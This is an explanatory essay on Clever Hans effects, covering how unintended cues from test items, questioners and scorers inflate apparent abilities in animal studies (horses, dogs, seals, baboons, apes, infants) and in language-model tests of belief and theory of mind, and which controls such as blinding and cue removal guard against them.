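# Clever Hans effects and unintended cueing in experiments on machine belief

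## What is a Clever Hans effect, and what do experiments on machine belief test?

In 1904, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read words and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Thousands of people watched him, including leading animal trainers, and nobody could find a signal. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed by experiment that Hans was picking up tiny movements his questioners made unintentionally, and that he failed nearly every problem when the questioner did not know the answer.

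A Clever Hans effect occurs when a subject passes a test by using cues the experimenter did not intend, and the experimenter mistakes this success for evidence of the ability being tested. A cue is any feature of the test or the tester that correlates with the right answer and that a subject can use without having the ability.

The effect involves a real skill, but not the one people credit. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, attributed the horse's performance to an unusual ability to perceive slight movements, together with intense attention and a rather limited memory that linked those movements to a few of the horse's own habits. He thought Hans was far better than the average person at seeing movement. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, also calls Hans incredibly clever, in ways unrelated to arithmetic.

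The effect also doesn't require anyone to cheat. Pfungst judged it very unlikely that the owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had deliberately trained the horse to follow signals. Von Osten had tried to teach Hans as one teaches a schoolchild, and Pfungst concluded that the horse's habit of watching people was a by-product of those failed lessons. During the tests, Hans got a bit of bread or carrot for a correct answer. Such a reward strengthens whatever behavior produces correct answers, whether that is counting or watching people.

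### Where a cue can enter

Cues can get into an experiment through the test item, through the questioner while the subject is answering, and through the scorer afterwards.

A cue can be part of the test item itself, without anyone being careless. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a case from infant research in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes act out two scenes in which one shape tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a "helper" pushed it to the top, and in the other a "hinderer" pushed it down. The babies then mostly reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants prefer those who behave well towards others.

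Five years later, a group led by D. Scarf noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top in the helper scene but never bounced in the hinderer scene. They restaged the play with the bounce in the helper scene, the hinderer scene, or both. The babies tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and they split evenly when both scenes had one. J. Kiley Hamlin, who led the 2007 study, replied that the new staging might have hidden the climber's goal from the babies. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Whether or not infants prefer helpers, the original team missed the bounce despite running several control experiments.

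Written tests have the same weakness. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe multiple-choice questions in which the correct option shares more words with the question than the wrong options do. Anything sensitive to word overlap can score well on such questions without understanding them.

Hans got his cues from the questioner. Experimenters usually know the answer they are hoping for, as *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* points out, and they reveal it without meaning to. For example, handlers of sniffer dogs may walk faster past a spot they believe is empty and linger where they know a target is, according to *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*. A language model cannot see its questioner, but a person who types follow-up questions during a test can unintentionally reveal the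 hoped-for answer through their wording.

The scorer comes in after the subject has finished, so the scorer cannot cue it. But a scorer who knows the right answer can still mistake an unclear response for the right one. Hans's taps were occasionally hard to count, and Pfungst repeated the series at once whenever there was doubt. Beran's rule is that whoever knows the answer should neither ask the question nor score the response.

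Researchers have three main controls against unintended cueing. Blinding keeps whoever questions, handles or scores the subject from knowing the right answer or the condition. Cue removal takes away a suspected cue and leaves the rest of the task unchanged, to test whether the subject still succeeds. A novel probe is a test item that the subject cannot have met or earned a reward on, so that no learned cue applies to it.

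A recent horse study, *Effect of horse sleep behavior on performance in a field-side spatial reversal learning test*, describes a modest form of blinding. The person who rewarded the horse did not know when the correct side was about to switch, because a colleague standing behind kept count and announced the switch. The general reasoning behind removing cues is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argued in 1990 that identifying the mental state behind an action requires finding out what the animal would have done if the circumstances had differed in some specific way, as the example of the bouncing climber illustrates.

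### How a language model answers

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing so that, given any text, it can compute a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text an experimenter supplies is called the prompt. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt, then computes new probabilities and picks again until it reaches a stopping point. The choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can give different answers.

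Experimenters read the answer in one of two ways. They can let the model write and then interpret the text, which may be a sentence, a number or the letter of an option. Or they can skip the writing and compare the probabilities of rival completions. Suppose a story ends with "Sally will look for the sandwich on the". The experimenter looks up the probability that the model assigns to "table" and to "floor" and counts the higher one as its answer. When a completion *c* runs to several tokens, its probability given the prompt *x* is a product:

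P(c | x) = P(c₁ | x) × P(c₂ | x, c₁) × P(c₃ | x, c₁, c₂) × …

Each method is open to cues in a different way. Free text needs a human or automatic scorer, who can be too generous. Probabilities need no such judgment, but they depend on everything that makes a string of words likely, including factors unrelated to the question. Common words tend to get higher probabilities than rare ones, and long completions tend to get lower probabilities than short ones because they multiply more factors below one. As Hu and colleagues note, an option that repeats words from the question will also presumably get a higher probability for that reason alone.

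Hans heard a question and, separately, watched a person, whereas a model in a text-only test receives both the question and any unintended cues from the questioner as words in the prompt. This makes the cues easier to find in principle, since the experimenter can keep a complete record of the input.

### Whether a model has beliefs of its own

Experiments on machine belief test whether a model has its own beliefs about the world and whether it can work out what someone else believes. These two claims are easy to confuse.

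People disagree about what would count as a model's own belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from interpretationism, the philosophical position that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and holds that belief. To measure belief in this sense, they had models judge uncertain yes-or-no matters in three settings: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would come out higher. Each setting had 500 cases, and they gave the model 16 different requests for each case. Some requests were for a probability, some were for a decision, and others set stakes, such as a bet at 2:1 odds.

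They then tested whether one number per case, *z*, could account for all 16 answers. The number lies between 0 and 1 and stands for the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed this link:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here aⱼ is the answer to request *j*, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The constants αⱼ and βⱼ set the degree of belief at which the model's answer changes from no to yes and how sharply it changes. The formula is deliberately simple, because a flexible enough formula could encode any behaviour in a single number, which would make the fit meaningless.

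Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and explained roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variance in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

This seems like good evidence that a strong model's answers are consistent across different wordings. Consistency matters because a "belief" inferred from a single prompt may only reflect cues in that prompt. But the evidence doesn't show what the model bases its number on. All 16 requests about a patient include the same description, and an irrelevant detail in it could push all 16 answers the same way. An interpretationist would presumably still call the result a belief, though a badly founded one.

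It is also unclear who or what would hold the belief. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which a model first learns a range of characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant". Smolin and Wilder found that a model's inferred beliefs shift while it reasons through a case, so for some purposes the belief may belong to a single run rather than to the model.

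### Whether a model can work out what others believe

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their behaviour from them. The usual test is a false-belief task, in which the experimenter asks the subject what someone with a false belief will think or do. The belief has to be false because if, for example, Sally is right about where her sandwich is, a subject who ignores Sally and just reports where the sandwich is will give the same answer as one who has thought about what she believes.

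In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used dolls for the best-known version, the Sally–Anne task. Researchers who test language models turn such scenes into vignettes, short written stories followed by a question. In the story Hu and colleagues use, Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room, and Anne moves it underneath the couch. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she returns. The sandwich is under the couch, but Sally will look on the table because she did not see Anne move it and still believes it is there. The experimenter asks about the real location to check that the subject has followed the story. This design is called unexpected transfer.

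In the other classic design, unexpected contents, a misleading container causes the false belief. A bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. She reads the label and believes that the bag contains chocolate, because the label is her only evidence.

Hu and colleagues report that when Michal Kosinski gave tasks of both kinds to 11 models, GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, solved 75 percent of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tasks had never measured it in people. Others suspected a Clever Hans effect. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) raises this possibility in its title, and *HANS, are you clever?* (2023) refers to numerous works that had already invoked the effect against claims of theory of mind in models.

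Hu and colleagues do not accept that one has to choose. They draw a comparison with the mirror test, in which an experimenter puts a red dot on a subject's forehead and watches whether the subject reaches for its own head when it sees its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test might still be a good one for children.

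A false-belief vignette can accidentally contain a shortcut of this kind. In an example from the same paper, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. The correct answer is that Anne will look in the kitchen. But a model could name the kitchen merely because forks are usually kept there, and it would give the same answer as a model that had tracked what Anne saw. Swapping the rooms would remove the cue, because the usual place for a fork would then be the wrong answer.

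Even if a model passes without any shortcut, by working out what Sally saw and therefore what she thinks, the test shows only that it can infer someone else's belief, not whether it has beliefs of its own. The sandwich and the couch exist only in the vignette, so the model may be like a person reading a crime novel, who can tell where the detective thinks the knife is without believing that the knife exists.

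Arguably, a model has to represent where the sandwich really is to treat Sally's belief as false, and that representation may already be a belief. But it would be a belief about a story that the prompt supplied in full, and the next prompt can put the sandwich in the fridge. Smolin and Wilder were looking for a degree of confidence about something the prompt leaves unsettled, which reappears when the request changes. Having beliefs also doesn't require the ability to track someone else's false belief, since a young child who fails the Sally–Anne task still has many beliefs about where the food is.

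## How did animal researchers keep experimenters from cueing their subjects?

Hans failed when his questioner didn't know the answer, and most controls that animal researchers have used since build on that result. Researchers either keep anyone who knows the answer where the animal can't perceive them, or withhold the answer from the people it can perceive.

### Hiding the person or hiding the answer

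The best-known device for hiding the experimenter is the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which Harlow and Bromer described in 1938 and many animal laboratories later used. It lets the experimenter see the animal without being seen, both while setting up a trial and while the animal responds. Beran writes that concern about cueing partly inspired the design. The apparatus blocks visual cues from the questioner, but it doesn't keep the scorer from knowing which choice is right.

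Blocking the view may not be enough either. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* warns that a dog can still hear people behind a screen. It might learn the sound of a pocket opening before a reward, or notice that the observers go quiet or hold their breath as it nears the target.

A computer can present the questions and score the answers, but a person in the room can still cue the animal. In Beran's first project as a graduate student, chimpanzees saw a numeral on a screen and collected dots one at a time until they thought they had that many. The computer judged the answer and played a tone or a buzz, and Beran handed over a treat when he heard the tone. His first instruction was never to look at the screen while a chimpanzee was working, because he couldn't cue an answer he didn't know.

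Where people have to run the test, they can follow Beran's rule by having one person prepare the trial without seeing the response and another see the response without knowing what it should be.

Putting the subject in another room can block cues, as a screen does. In 2004, Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested Rico, a border collie that fetched objects by name. The experimenter laid out ten objects in one room while the owner waited with Rico in another. The owner then asked for an object, and Rico went to find it in the other room, where he could see neither person. He brought back the right object 37 times out of 40. The owner knew the answer but couldn't react while Rico was choosing, and the scorer had little to interpret because Rico carried his choice back in his mouth.

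In *Vocal usage learning and vocal comprehension learning in harbor seals*, Duengen, Jadoul and Ravignani (2024) kept the experimenter close to the animal but unaware of which recording it was hearing. They trained two seals to respond to recordings of their own calls. Each seal had two types of call and had to respond with the same type as the recording. A computer played the recordings while the experimenter listened to white noise through headphones. In the first experiment, one seal needed only five sessions and the other only four to get at least 80 percent right in four consecutive sessions.

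Duengen and colleagues call this a double-blind procedure, but the experimenter was blind only during the question. The noise stopped in time for the experimenter to hear the seal's response and compare it, by ear and on a screen, with the call type the computer had played. An experimenter who hoped for a match could have heard one in an unclear call. The risk was probably small, because the experimenter had scored 100 percent on a test of telling the two call types apart, the researchers checked the scores against audio and video recordings, and their acoustic measurements showed that the types stayed distinct.

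Fully blind testing also makes it hard to reward a dog for correct responses, because nobody present knows which responses are correct. Rewarding every response may encourage false alarms, but the dog may lose interest if it is never rewarded. One solution is for the handler to call out the dog's response so that someone out of sight who knows the answer can confirm it. Another is to use a machine like the one the researcher T. L. Edwards built, a carousel of scent samples with infrared beams to measure how long a dog kept its nose at each sample and a feeder to reward correct responses automatically.

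None of this helps if the cue is in the test item. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes a group of medical detection dogs whose performance suddenly dropped. Their trainers, Guest and colleagues, found that the dogs had been helped by whether someone had put a dipstick in the urine samples. Other dogs that had supposedly learned to detect low levels of an explosive were responding to chemicals from the pipettes used to prepare it. Blinding the handler would not have helped in either case. The usual control is a matched blank, a sample without the target that has gone through the same containers, gloves and preparation, so that the dog can't use those smells to tell the samples apart.

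### Handlers who expected to find something

Police dogs show what can happen without blinding, because a handler works beside the dog and decides whether it has found anything. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) tested 18 handler-dog teams certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. According to the researchers' university, UC Davis (2011), the tests took place in a church that none of the teams had visited and that was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives.

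The researchers left one of four rooms unchanged, put a piece of red paper in another, hid decoys (sausage and tennis balls) in a third, and put red paper at the location of a decoy in the fourth. They told the handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms. But no room contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was a mistake. Each team searched each room twice, for five minutes at a time, in an order that varied between teams. Whenever a handler believed the dog had alerted, an observer wrote down the location the handler indicated.

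Handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches. The average number didn't differ between the four conditions, but the locations did. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls. Searches with no alerts, the correct result, were more common in the rooms without paper.

The paper seems to have affected where handlers reported alerts more than how many they reported. The rooms without paper aren't a clean baseline, though, since the handlers had reason to expect scents there too. To find out how many alerts came from expectation alone, the researchers would have needed a room that the handlers believed contained no scents.

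The design of this experiment doesn't show that the handlers' beliefs affected what the dogs did, although Beran draws that conclusion and cites the experiment as an example of cueing. The observer recorded what the handlers reported, and, as a later paper by DeChant, Ford and Hall points out, nobody directly observed how the dogs behaved. A handler who saw red paper on a cupboard might have cued the dog by slowing down and staring at the cupboard, and the dog might have responded by sitting, which was its trained signal. Or the dog might have given the cupboard an ordinary sniff, and the handler, expecting drugs, might have called the sniff an alert. In the second case the dog would have made no mistake, but the observer would have recorded the same thing as in the first.

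Handlers can easily misread a dog. In the 2026 study *Insights from the field*, handlers said they have to make judgment calls because a dog's response can be subtle or ambiguous. Lit wanted someone to repeat the experiment on video to look for hidden cues. Video could also distinguish between the two explanations, as long as whoever judged the dogs' behavior didn't know where the paper was.

The difference between cueing and misreading may not matter much to someone whose car the police search, since the alert is unreliable in both cases. According to the legal website animallaw.info, courts will probably become less willing to ignore either possibility. The difference matters a lot for a claim about dogs, because a cued dog has responded to its handler, while a handler's misreading is evidence only about the handler.

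In an old experiment, students who believed their rats had been bred to solve mazes recorded better performance than students who believed the opposite, although the researchers had assigned ordinary rats at random. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, cite this as evidence of observer bias, in which expectations distort what people record. But the students may also have handled the supposedly clever rats differently, causing them to actually run better.

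DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tested a weaker kind of handler knowledge and filmed the dogs. They recruited 20 professional teams and 39 teams that do scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target scent each and the third contained none. Half the handlers knew there were exactly two targets and one empty area. The others knew only that they had three areas to search.

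Knowing the number of targets made no measurable difference to how often handlers called false alerts. In the empty area, 40 percent of professional handlers and 51 percent of sport handlers called one. But when sport handlers didn't know the number, they spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. The professional teams showed no significant difference on either measure.

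These results don't contradict those of Lit and colleagues. Knowing how many targets there are doesn't tell handlers where they are, so the handlers had no particular spot to favor. The instructions also may not have changed their beliefs much, since the two groups gave similar answers when DeChant and colleagues asked them afterwards how strongly they had expected a scent in the third area. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were no more, yet two of them still called an alert in the empty area. This is slight evidence against blaming every false alert on expectation.

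The videos also show that a dog can show some interest in the right place while its handler reports nothing. When professional teams missed a target, their dogs had sniffed at it for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a comparable spot nearby. For sport dogs, the difference was about 3 seconds.

In a second experiment, 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams searched once while an experimenter who knew the target's location watched them, and once while she faced a wall. Accuracy was about the same in both searches. DeChant and colleagues note that she was a trained researcher who knew about unintentional cueing, and that a judge with a stake in the result might behave differently. They call the second search double-blind, although the experimenter, who knew the answer, was still in the room. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* requires that nobody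 present know the answer, and it cites studies in which dogs did worse once researchers introduced double-blind testing.

### Owners who had no measurable effect

An animal isn't necessarily using a cue just because one could be there. Many experimenters have tested whether dogs can find food by following a pointing finger, usually with the owner sitting behind the dog and holding it. In one such study, Hauser and colleagues threw out almost 19 percent of their trials because people had made mistakes that might have influenced the dog, such as letting go of it too early, but they didn't test whether the mistakes had any effect.

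*Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* describes an attempt to find out. The researchers put two flower pots in front of each of 69 dogs and told the owners that only one pot contained food. In fact both pots always did, so smell couldn't favor either. They instructed the owners not to influence their dogs and then varied what the owners believed:

- 17 owners wore blindfolds and earphones while the experimenter pointed at a pot.
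- 18 owners saw the pointing and believed that the food was in that pot.
- 17 owners saw the pointing and believed that the food was in the other pot.
- 17 owners saw no pointing, but the experimenter told them which pot supposedly had the food.

Over 20 trials each, the dogs in all three groups that saw the pointing followed it more often than chance, and their owners' beliefs made no measurable difference. The dogs in the last group, which saw no pointing, chose at random. This result is the most informative because the owner was those dogs' main possible source of information about the "right" pot.

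The researchers then tested whether owners could influence their dogs' choices at all. They told the owners of another 31 dogs to send the dog to a particular pot, using gestures and commands if they liked. When the experimenter didn't point, 10 of 16 dogs followed their owners more often than chance. When the experimenter had first pointed at the other pot, only 2 of 15 did. So the dogs responded to their owners' deliberate signals, but the researchers found no influence from owners who were trying not to give any.

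This is decent evidence against a large owner effect in this task, but with 17 or 18 dogs in a group, a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The dogs also had little reason to learn their owners' unintended cues. Unlike Hans, who got food only for correct answers, they got food from whichever pot they chose, and the only penalty for a "wrong" choice was the experimenter saying so.

### Whether mistakes can rule out cueing

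An animal's errors can be more informative than its successes. In *Inherently Analog Quantity Representations in Olive Baboons (Papio anubis)*, Barnard, Hughes and colleagues (2013) let eight zoo baboons choose between two cups holding different numbers of peanuts, from one to eight, and keep the contents of the cup they chose. The baboons did worse when the ratio of the smaller number to the larger was closer to one. They chose the larger amount about 75 percent of the time for easy pairs, such as one against four, and about 55 percent for the hardest pairs.

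We would expect that pattern if the baboons were estimating the amounts. It's harder to explain by cueing, because the experimenters had counted the peanuts and knew which cup held more, even when the comparison was difficult for a baboon, such as seven against eight. Barnard and colleagues argue that if the baboons had been following the experimenter's cues, they should have been accurate on the close pairs too.

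The argument holds only if the cue is equally strong for every pair, and it might not be. An experimenter may be less invested in the outcome when the cups hold seven and eight peanuts than when they hold one and eight. The baboon would then get a weaker cue for the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, and its errors would look the same as those of a baboon estimating amounts. So the error pattern makes simple cueing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

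Barnard and colleagues also argue that the baboons chose the larger amount the first time they saw each pair, before they could have learned to use a cue. But the baboons had already done an average of about 54 training trials with one peanut against two, so they had some opportunity to learn.

Besides making these arguments, the researchers ran a control condition with two of the baboons, Pearl and Ursala. One experimenter filled one cup and a second filled the other, and neither knew how many peanuts the other had put in. In the first session, Pearl chose the larger amount in 19 of 24 trials and Ursala in 17 of 24, both significantly better than chance.

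This is much stronger evidence, although the blinding may have been incomplete. The control used only two pairs, one peanut against two and two against nine. An experimenter who knew this and held nine peanuts would know she had the larger amount, and one who held a single peanut would know she had the smaller. Only an experimenter with two peanuts would not have known which she had. More pairs with overlapping numbers would have fixed this. Both pairs were also easy, so the control doesn't show whether the baboons would still have made more errors on close ratios under blind conditions.

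### How often researchers use blinding

Beran wrote his 2012 article out of frustration, having just reviewed a paper in which one experimenter prepared each trial, presented it, watched the animal respond and recorded the response. He complained that too many such papers were getting through peer review, and that some researchers had forgotten about cueing or never learned about it. When he asked for better controls, some replied that people test children this way, or that another group had already used the method with a different species. He was also unimpressed by assurances that the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave no feedback, since people can't reliably tell what cues they are giving. At a minimum, he wants control trials in which cueing is impossible, to see whether the animal does as well as before.

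The figures support his complaint, although they measure something slightly different. Holman and colleagues cite a survey of 960 studies in five animal behavior journals, of which only 6.3 percent were blind. Studies from biology departments were less likely to be blind than those from psychology departments. Holman and colleagues also used software to search 12,710 papers from across the life sciences for signs of blinding. They classified 13.4 percent as blind and found no change since 2000.

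Holman and colleagues then compared 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The non-blind experiment reported the larger effect in 53 of the pairs, and on average non-blind effects were about 27 percent larger. They warn that this is a correlation, since researchers who use blinding may also be more careful in other ways. The comparison also concerns how people record data, so a study might count as blind even if a researcher cued the animal throughout the test and then gave the video to a blind scorer.

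Later sources suggest the problem continues. *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)* reports a survey by Tuyttens and colleagues in which only a minority of people at a major conference on applied animal behavior knew they needed to control for observer bias and experimenter expectations. In *Bored at home?*, a 2022 review of studies on improving the living conditions of laboratory rats and mice, about 25 percent of the studies reported blinding. The review suggests that automated tests may partly explain the low figure, since they have no experimenter to blind.

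Some formal standards now include blinding. *EthoCRED*, a 2024 framework for judging studies of how chemicals affect animal behavior, has a criterion for whether the experimenters were blind both when they ran the trials and when they analyzed them. Failing this criterion doesn't automatically disqualify a study, because some treatments are visible to anyone who looks at the animal.

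## How can a test be built that learned cues cannot solve?

Blinding works well when the question isn't about the person in the room, as with arithmetic. In a test of theory of mind, the subject has to watch somebody to predict what that person will do, and the person's visible behavior may be enough to give the answer. Suppose a chimpanzee begs from a woman who is facing it and ignores one who has her back turned. It may understand that only the first woman can see it, or it may have learned that people who face it hand over food more often. Blinding the women to the correct choice wouldn't help, because they would still be facing in different directions.

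### The behavior-rule objection

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, state this problem in general terms. They accept that chimpanzees form abstract ideas about behavior. A chimpanzee that has often seen others purse their lips and bristle their hair probably has a concept of a threat display, expects charging or hitting to follow, and acts accordingly. They question whether chimpanzees also represent things they can't observe, such as what another animal sees or knows.

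Their main example is a set of experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for food. An experimenter hid the food in one of two cups between them and gave the subordinate a head start. The subordinate approached the food more often when it alone had watched the hiding than when the dominant had watched too. A subordinate that knew what the dominant had seen would behave this way, but so would one that followed a rule about behavior, such as staying away from food if the dominant was present and facing it when it was hidden.

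In one control, the experimenters moved the food after hiding it, and the subordinate was more willing to search if the dominant had missed the move. In another, they replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not. The rule covers both cases, because in each the dominant that might compete for the food wasn't there when the food reached its final place.

Povinelli and Vonk think that further controls of this kind will never settle the matter. A chimpanzee that reasons about seeing must use the dominant's position and orientation to work out what the dominant saw. It must therefore already have noticed the behavior that the rule depends on, and the rule alone would be enough. Removing the cues doesn't help, because if the experimenter hid the dominant's position and orientation, even a chimpanzee with theory of mind could not tell what the dominant had seen.

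Defenders of chimpanzee theory of mind have replied that a single concept of seeing is simpler than a long list of separate rules. Povinelli and Vonk answer that an animal with this concept would still need the rules, so adding the concept makes the explanation longer. This seems a bit hasty, since a concept of seeing could help in new situations that none of the rules cover. Povinelli and Vonk accept that some imaginable data would favor the mental-state explanation, but they deny that the existing data do.

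Call and Tomasello (2008) complain that skeptics "cling" to explanations based on behavioral rules, though they concede that such an explanation is almost always possible. They credit much of the recent success with chimpanzees to experiments that resemble situations the animals meet in the wild, especially competition. Povinelli and Vonk consider those experiments the least informative, because evolution is most likely to have given chimpanzees specialized rules for those situations.

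### How the goggles test works

The proposed solution is to make the subject rely on something that only its own experience could have taught it. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested the design in 1998, and it became known as the goggles test because one version uses two pairs of mirrored goggles. Povinelli and Vonk describe it with buckets:

1. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds herself in total darkness. With a blue bucket over her head, she can still see.
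2. She never sees anyone else wear either bucket.
3. Two people then appear with the buckets over their heads, and she can beg from either of them.
4. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she has apparently used her own experience to work out who can see her.

The two people look the same apart from the color of their buckets, and the chimpanzee has never had a chance to connect either color with how people behave. If she has learned that people with covered faces don't respond, that rule applies equally to both people. A preference for blue could still produce the same choice, so the experimenter should swap the colors for half of the animals.

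Letting an animal try the covering itself does not rule out learned cues. In an earlier experiment, Povinelli and colleagues gave chimpanzees experience with opaque buckets, then let them beg from someone with a bucket over her head or someone with a bucket on her shoulder. The chimpanzees showed no preference. A preference would have proved little anyway, because they had had many chances to see how people behave with their faces covered. Povinelli and Vonk therefore say that the cue must also be arbitrary, and that the subject must never have seen others behave in association with it.

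### Infants who had worn a blindfold

Meltzoff and Brooks tried a version with 18-month-old infants in 2008. *The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes how some infants experienced an opaque blindfold and others a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through. A blindfolded adult then turned towards one of two objects. Infants who had experienced the trick blindfold followed her gaze more than the others.

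This concerns only what someone can see. *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, recounts how Senju and colleagues added a false-belief task in 2011. They gave 18 infants five minutes' experience with opaque blindfolds and another 18 infants five minutes' experience with trick blindfolds. All the infants then watched the same video of a woman behind a panel with two windows and a box in front of each window. In the opening trials, the windows lit up, a chime sounded and she reached through the window nearest a toy.

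In the test trial, a puppet put the toy in the left-hand box. The woman put on a blindfold that looked like the infants' own, and the puppet took the toy out and left with it. She removed the blindfold, the windows lit up, and an eye tracker recorded where the infants looked.

If the woman couldn't see through the blindfold, she should still believe the toy was in the left-hand box. Of the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold, 14 of 18 looked first at the left-hand window, compared with 6 of 18 who had worn the trick blindfold (p = 0.018, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the blindfolds had no effect). The infants in the trick group showed no clear expectation, which makes sense because a woman who had watched the toy leave would have no reason to open either box.

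Nothing in the woman's behavior can explain the difference between the groups, since both watched the same video. But the difference could have arisen earlier. Kano and colleagues list three possibilities that Heyes raised:

- The trick group may have found the blindfold in the video less distracting and been more likely to notice the puppet taking the toy.
- The infants may have recognized the cloth as similar to cloth they knew from home.
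- The experimenter may have acted differently when showing the two kinds of blindfold.

The last possibility is ordinary experimenter cueing.

### Chimpanzees and apes behind a screen

An early test of chimpanzees, using buckets with opaque or see-through visors, gave a negative result. Karg and colleagues then tested 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. Each animal spent eight minutes with an opaque face mask on one day, and eight minutes with a fly-screen mask it could see through on another. Afterwards the experimenter held up a similar-looking mask, which was always opaque so that she couldn't react to anything in view, and turned towards one of two toys. The chimpanzees looked at the correct toy in about 60 percent of trials, whichever mask they had experienced.

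Karg and colleagues suspected that following someone's gaze is too quick and automatic to reveal what a chimpanzee understands. For their second experiment, they trained 19 chimpanzees to steal food from a human competitor, and 18 went on to the test. Each chimpanzee could reach into one of two boxes, but the competitor sat opposite and pulled the food away if she saw its hand.

One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. While the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see a peanut through the screen. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. Over 24 trials each, the chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56 percent of the time, which is slightly but significantly better than chance. They did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent.

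This result is weak evidence. The chimpanzees got food only when they chose the opaque box, so they could have learned which lid led to food. Karg and colleagues found no improvement between the first and second sessions or between the first and last trials, but the preference was so weak that they could easily have missed a little learning. The preference disappeared when the experimenter left the room, but they ran that control only with the opaque and transparent lids, so it doesn't rule out a simple preference for the opaque lid over the screen.

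The experimenter also knew which lid was which. She kept her hands in her lap and looked down between the boxes, and the chimpanzees couldn't see her eyes. These precautions are sensible, but Beran objected to relying on this kind of self-control.

Kano and colleagues avoided the problem of rewards by measuring where apes looked. They gave each of 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans about five minutes of experience with one of two barriers, with a short reminder on the day of the test. Both barriers were frames covered in white cloth and looked the same from a distance, but one was see-through up close.

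The apes then watched a video in which someone in an ape costume, called Kong, hid an object in one of two boxes while a man looked on. The man went behind a barrier that looked like the one the apes had experienced. Kong moved the object to the second box, then took it out and left. The man came back and reached between the boxes for six seconds, without showing which he would choose. The apes sipped juice throughout, regardless of where they looked.

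For each ape, the researchers calculated a looking score:

score = (T − D) / (T + D)

T is the time the ape spent looking at the box where the man had last seen the object, and D is the time it spent looking at the other. A score of 1 means the ape looked only at the box the man should search, and 0 means it divided its time equally between the two.

The apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the box where the man had last seen the object (p = 0.019). Those that had experienced the see-through barrier showed no significant preference, and the two groups differed (p = 0.033). But the groups didn't differ in which box they looked at first. Kano and colleagues point out that total looking time has also given more consistent results than first looks in similar studies of people.

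They had prepared for Heyes's objections. The two groups paid equal attention to the barrier and to Kong's movements, the cloth was unfamiliar, and the same experimenters performed the same actions with both barriers. That last precaution depends on the experimenters behaving consistently, since anyone showing objects through a barrier would almost certainly know whether it was see-through.

### Whether a rule about lines of sight is enough

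The remaining objection is that an ape could learn about the barrier without having any idea of seeing as a mental state. It may have learned only whether the barrier blocks a straight line between eyes and objects. It could then apply a rule it already had, that people search for an object where they last had a clear line to it. The table compares what different explanations predict for the experiment by Kano and colleagues.

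| How the ape predicts the man's search | After the opaque barrier | After the see-through barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Looks where the object was last | Second box | Second box |
| Assumes that anything solid-looking blocks his view | First box | First box |
| Uses a line-of-sight rule and what it learned about the barrier | First box | No preference |
| Works out what he saw and believes | First box | No preference |
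| Observed looking times | First box | No preference |

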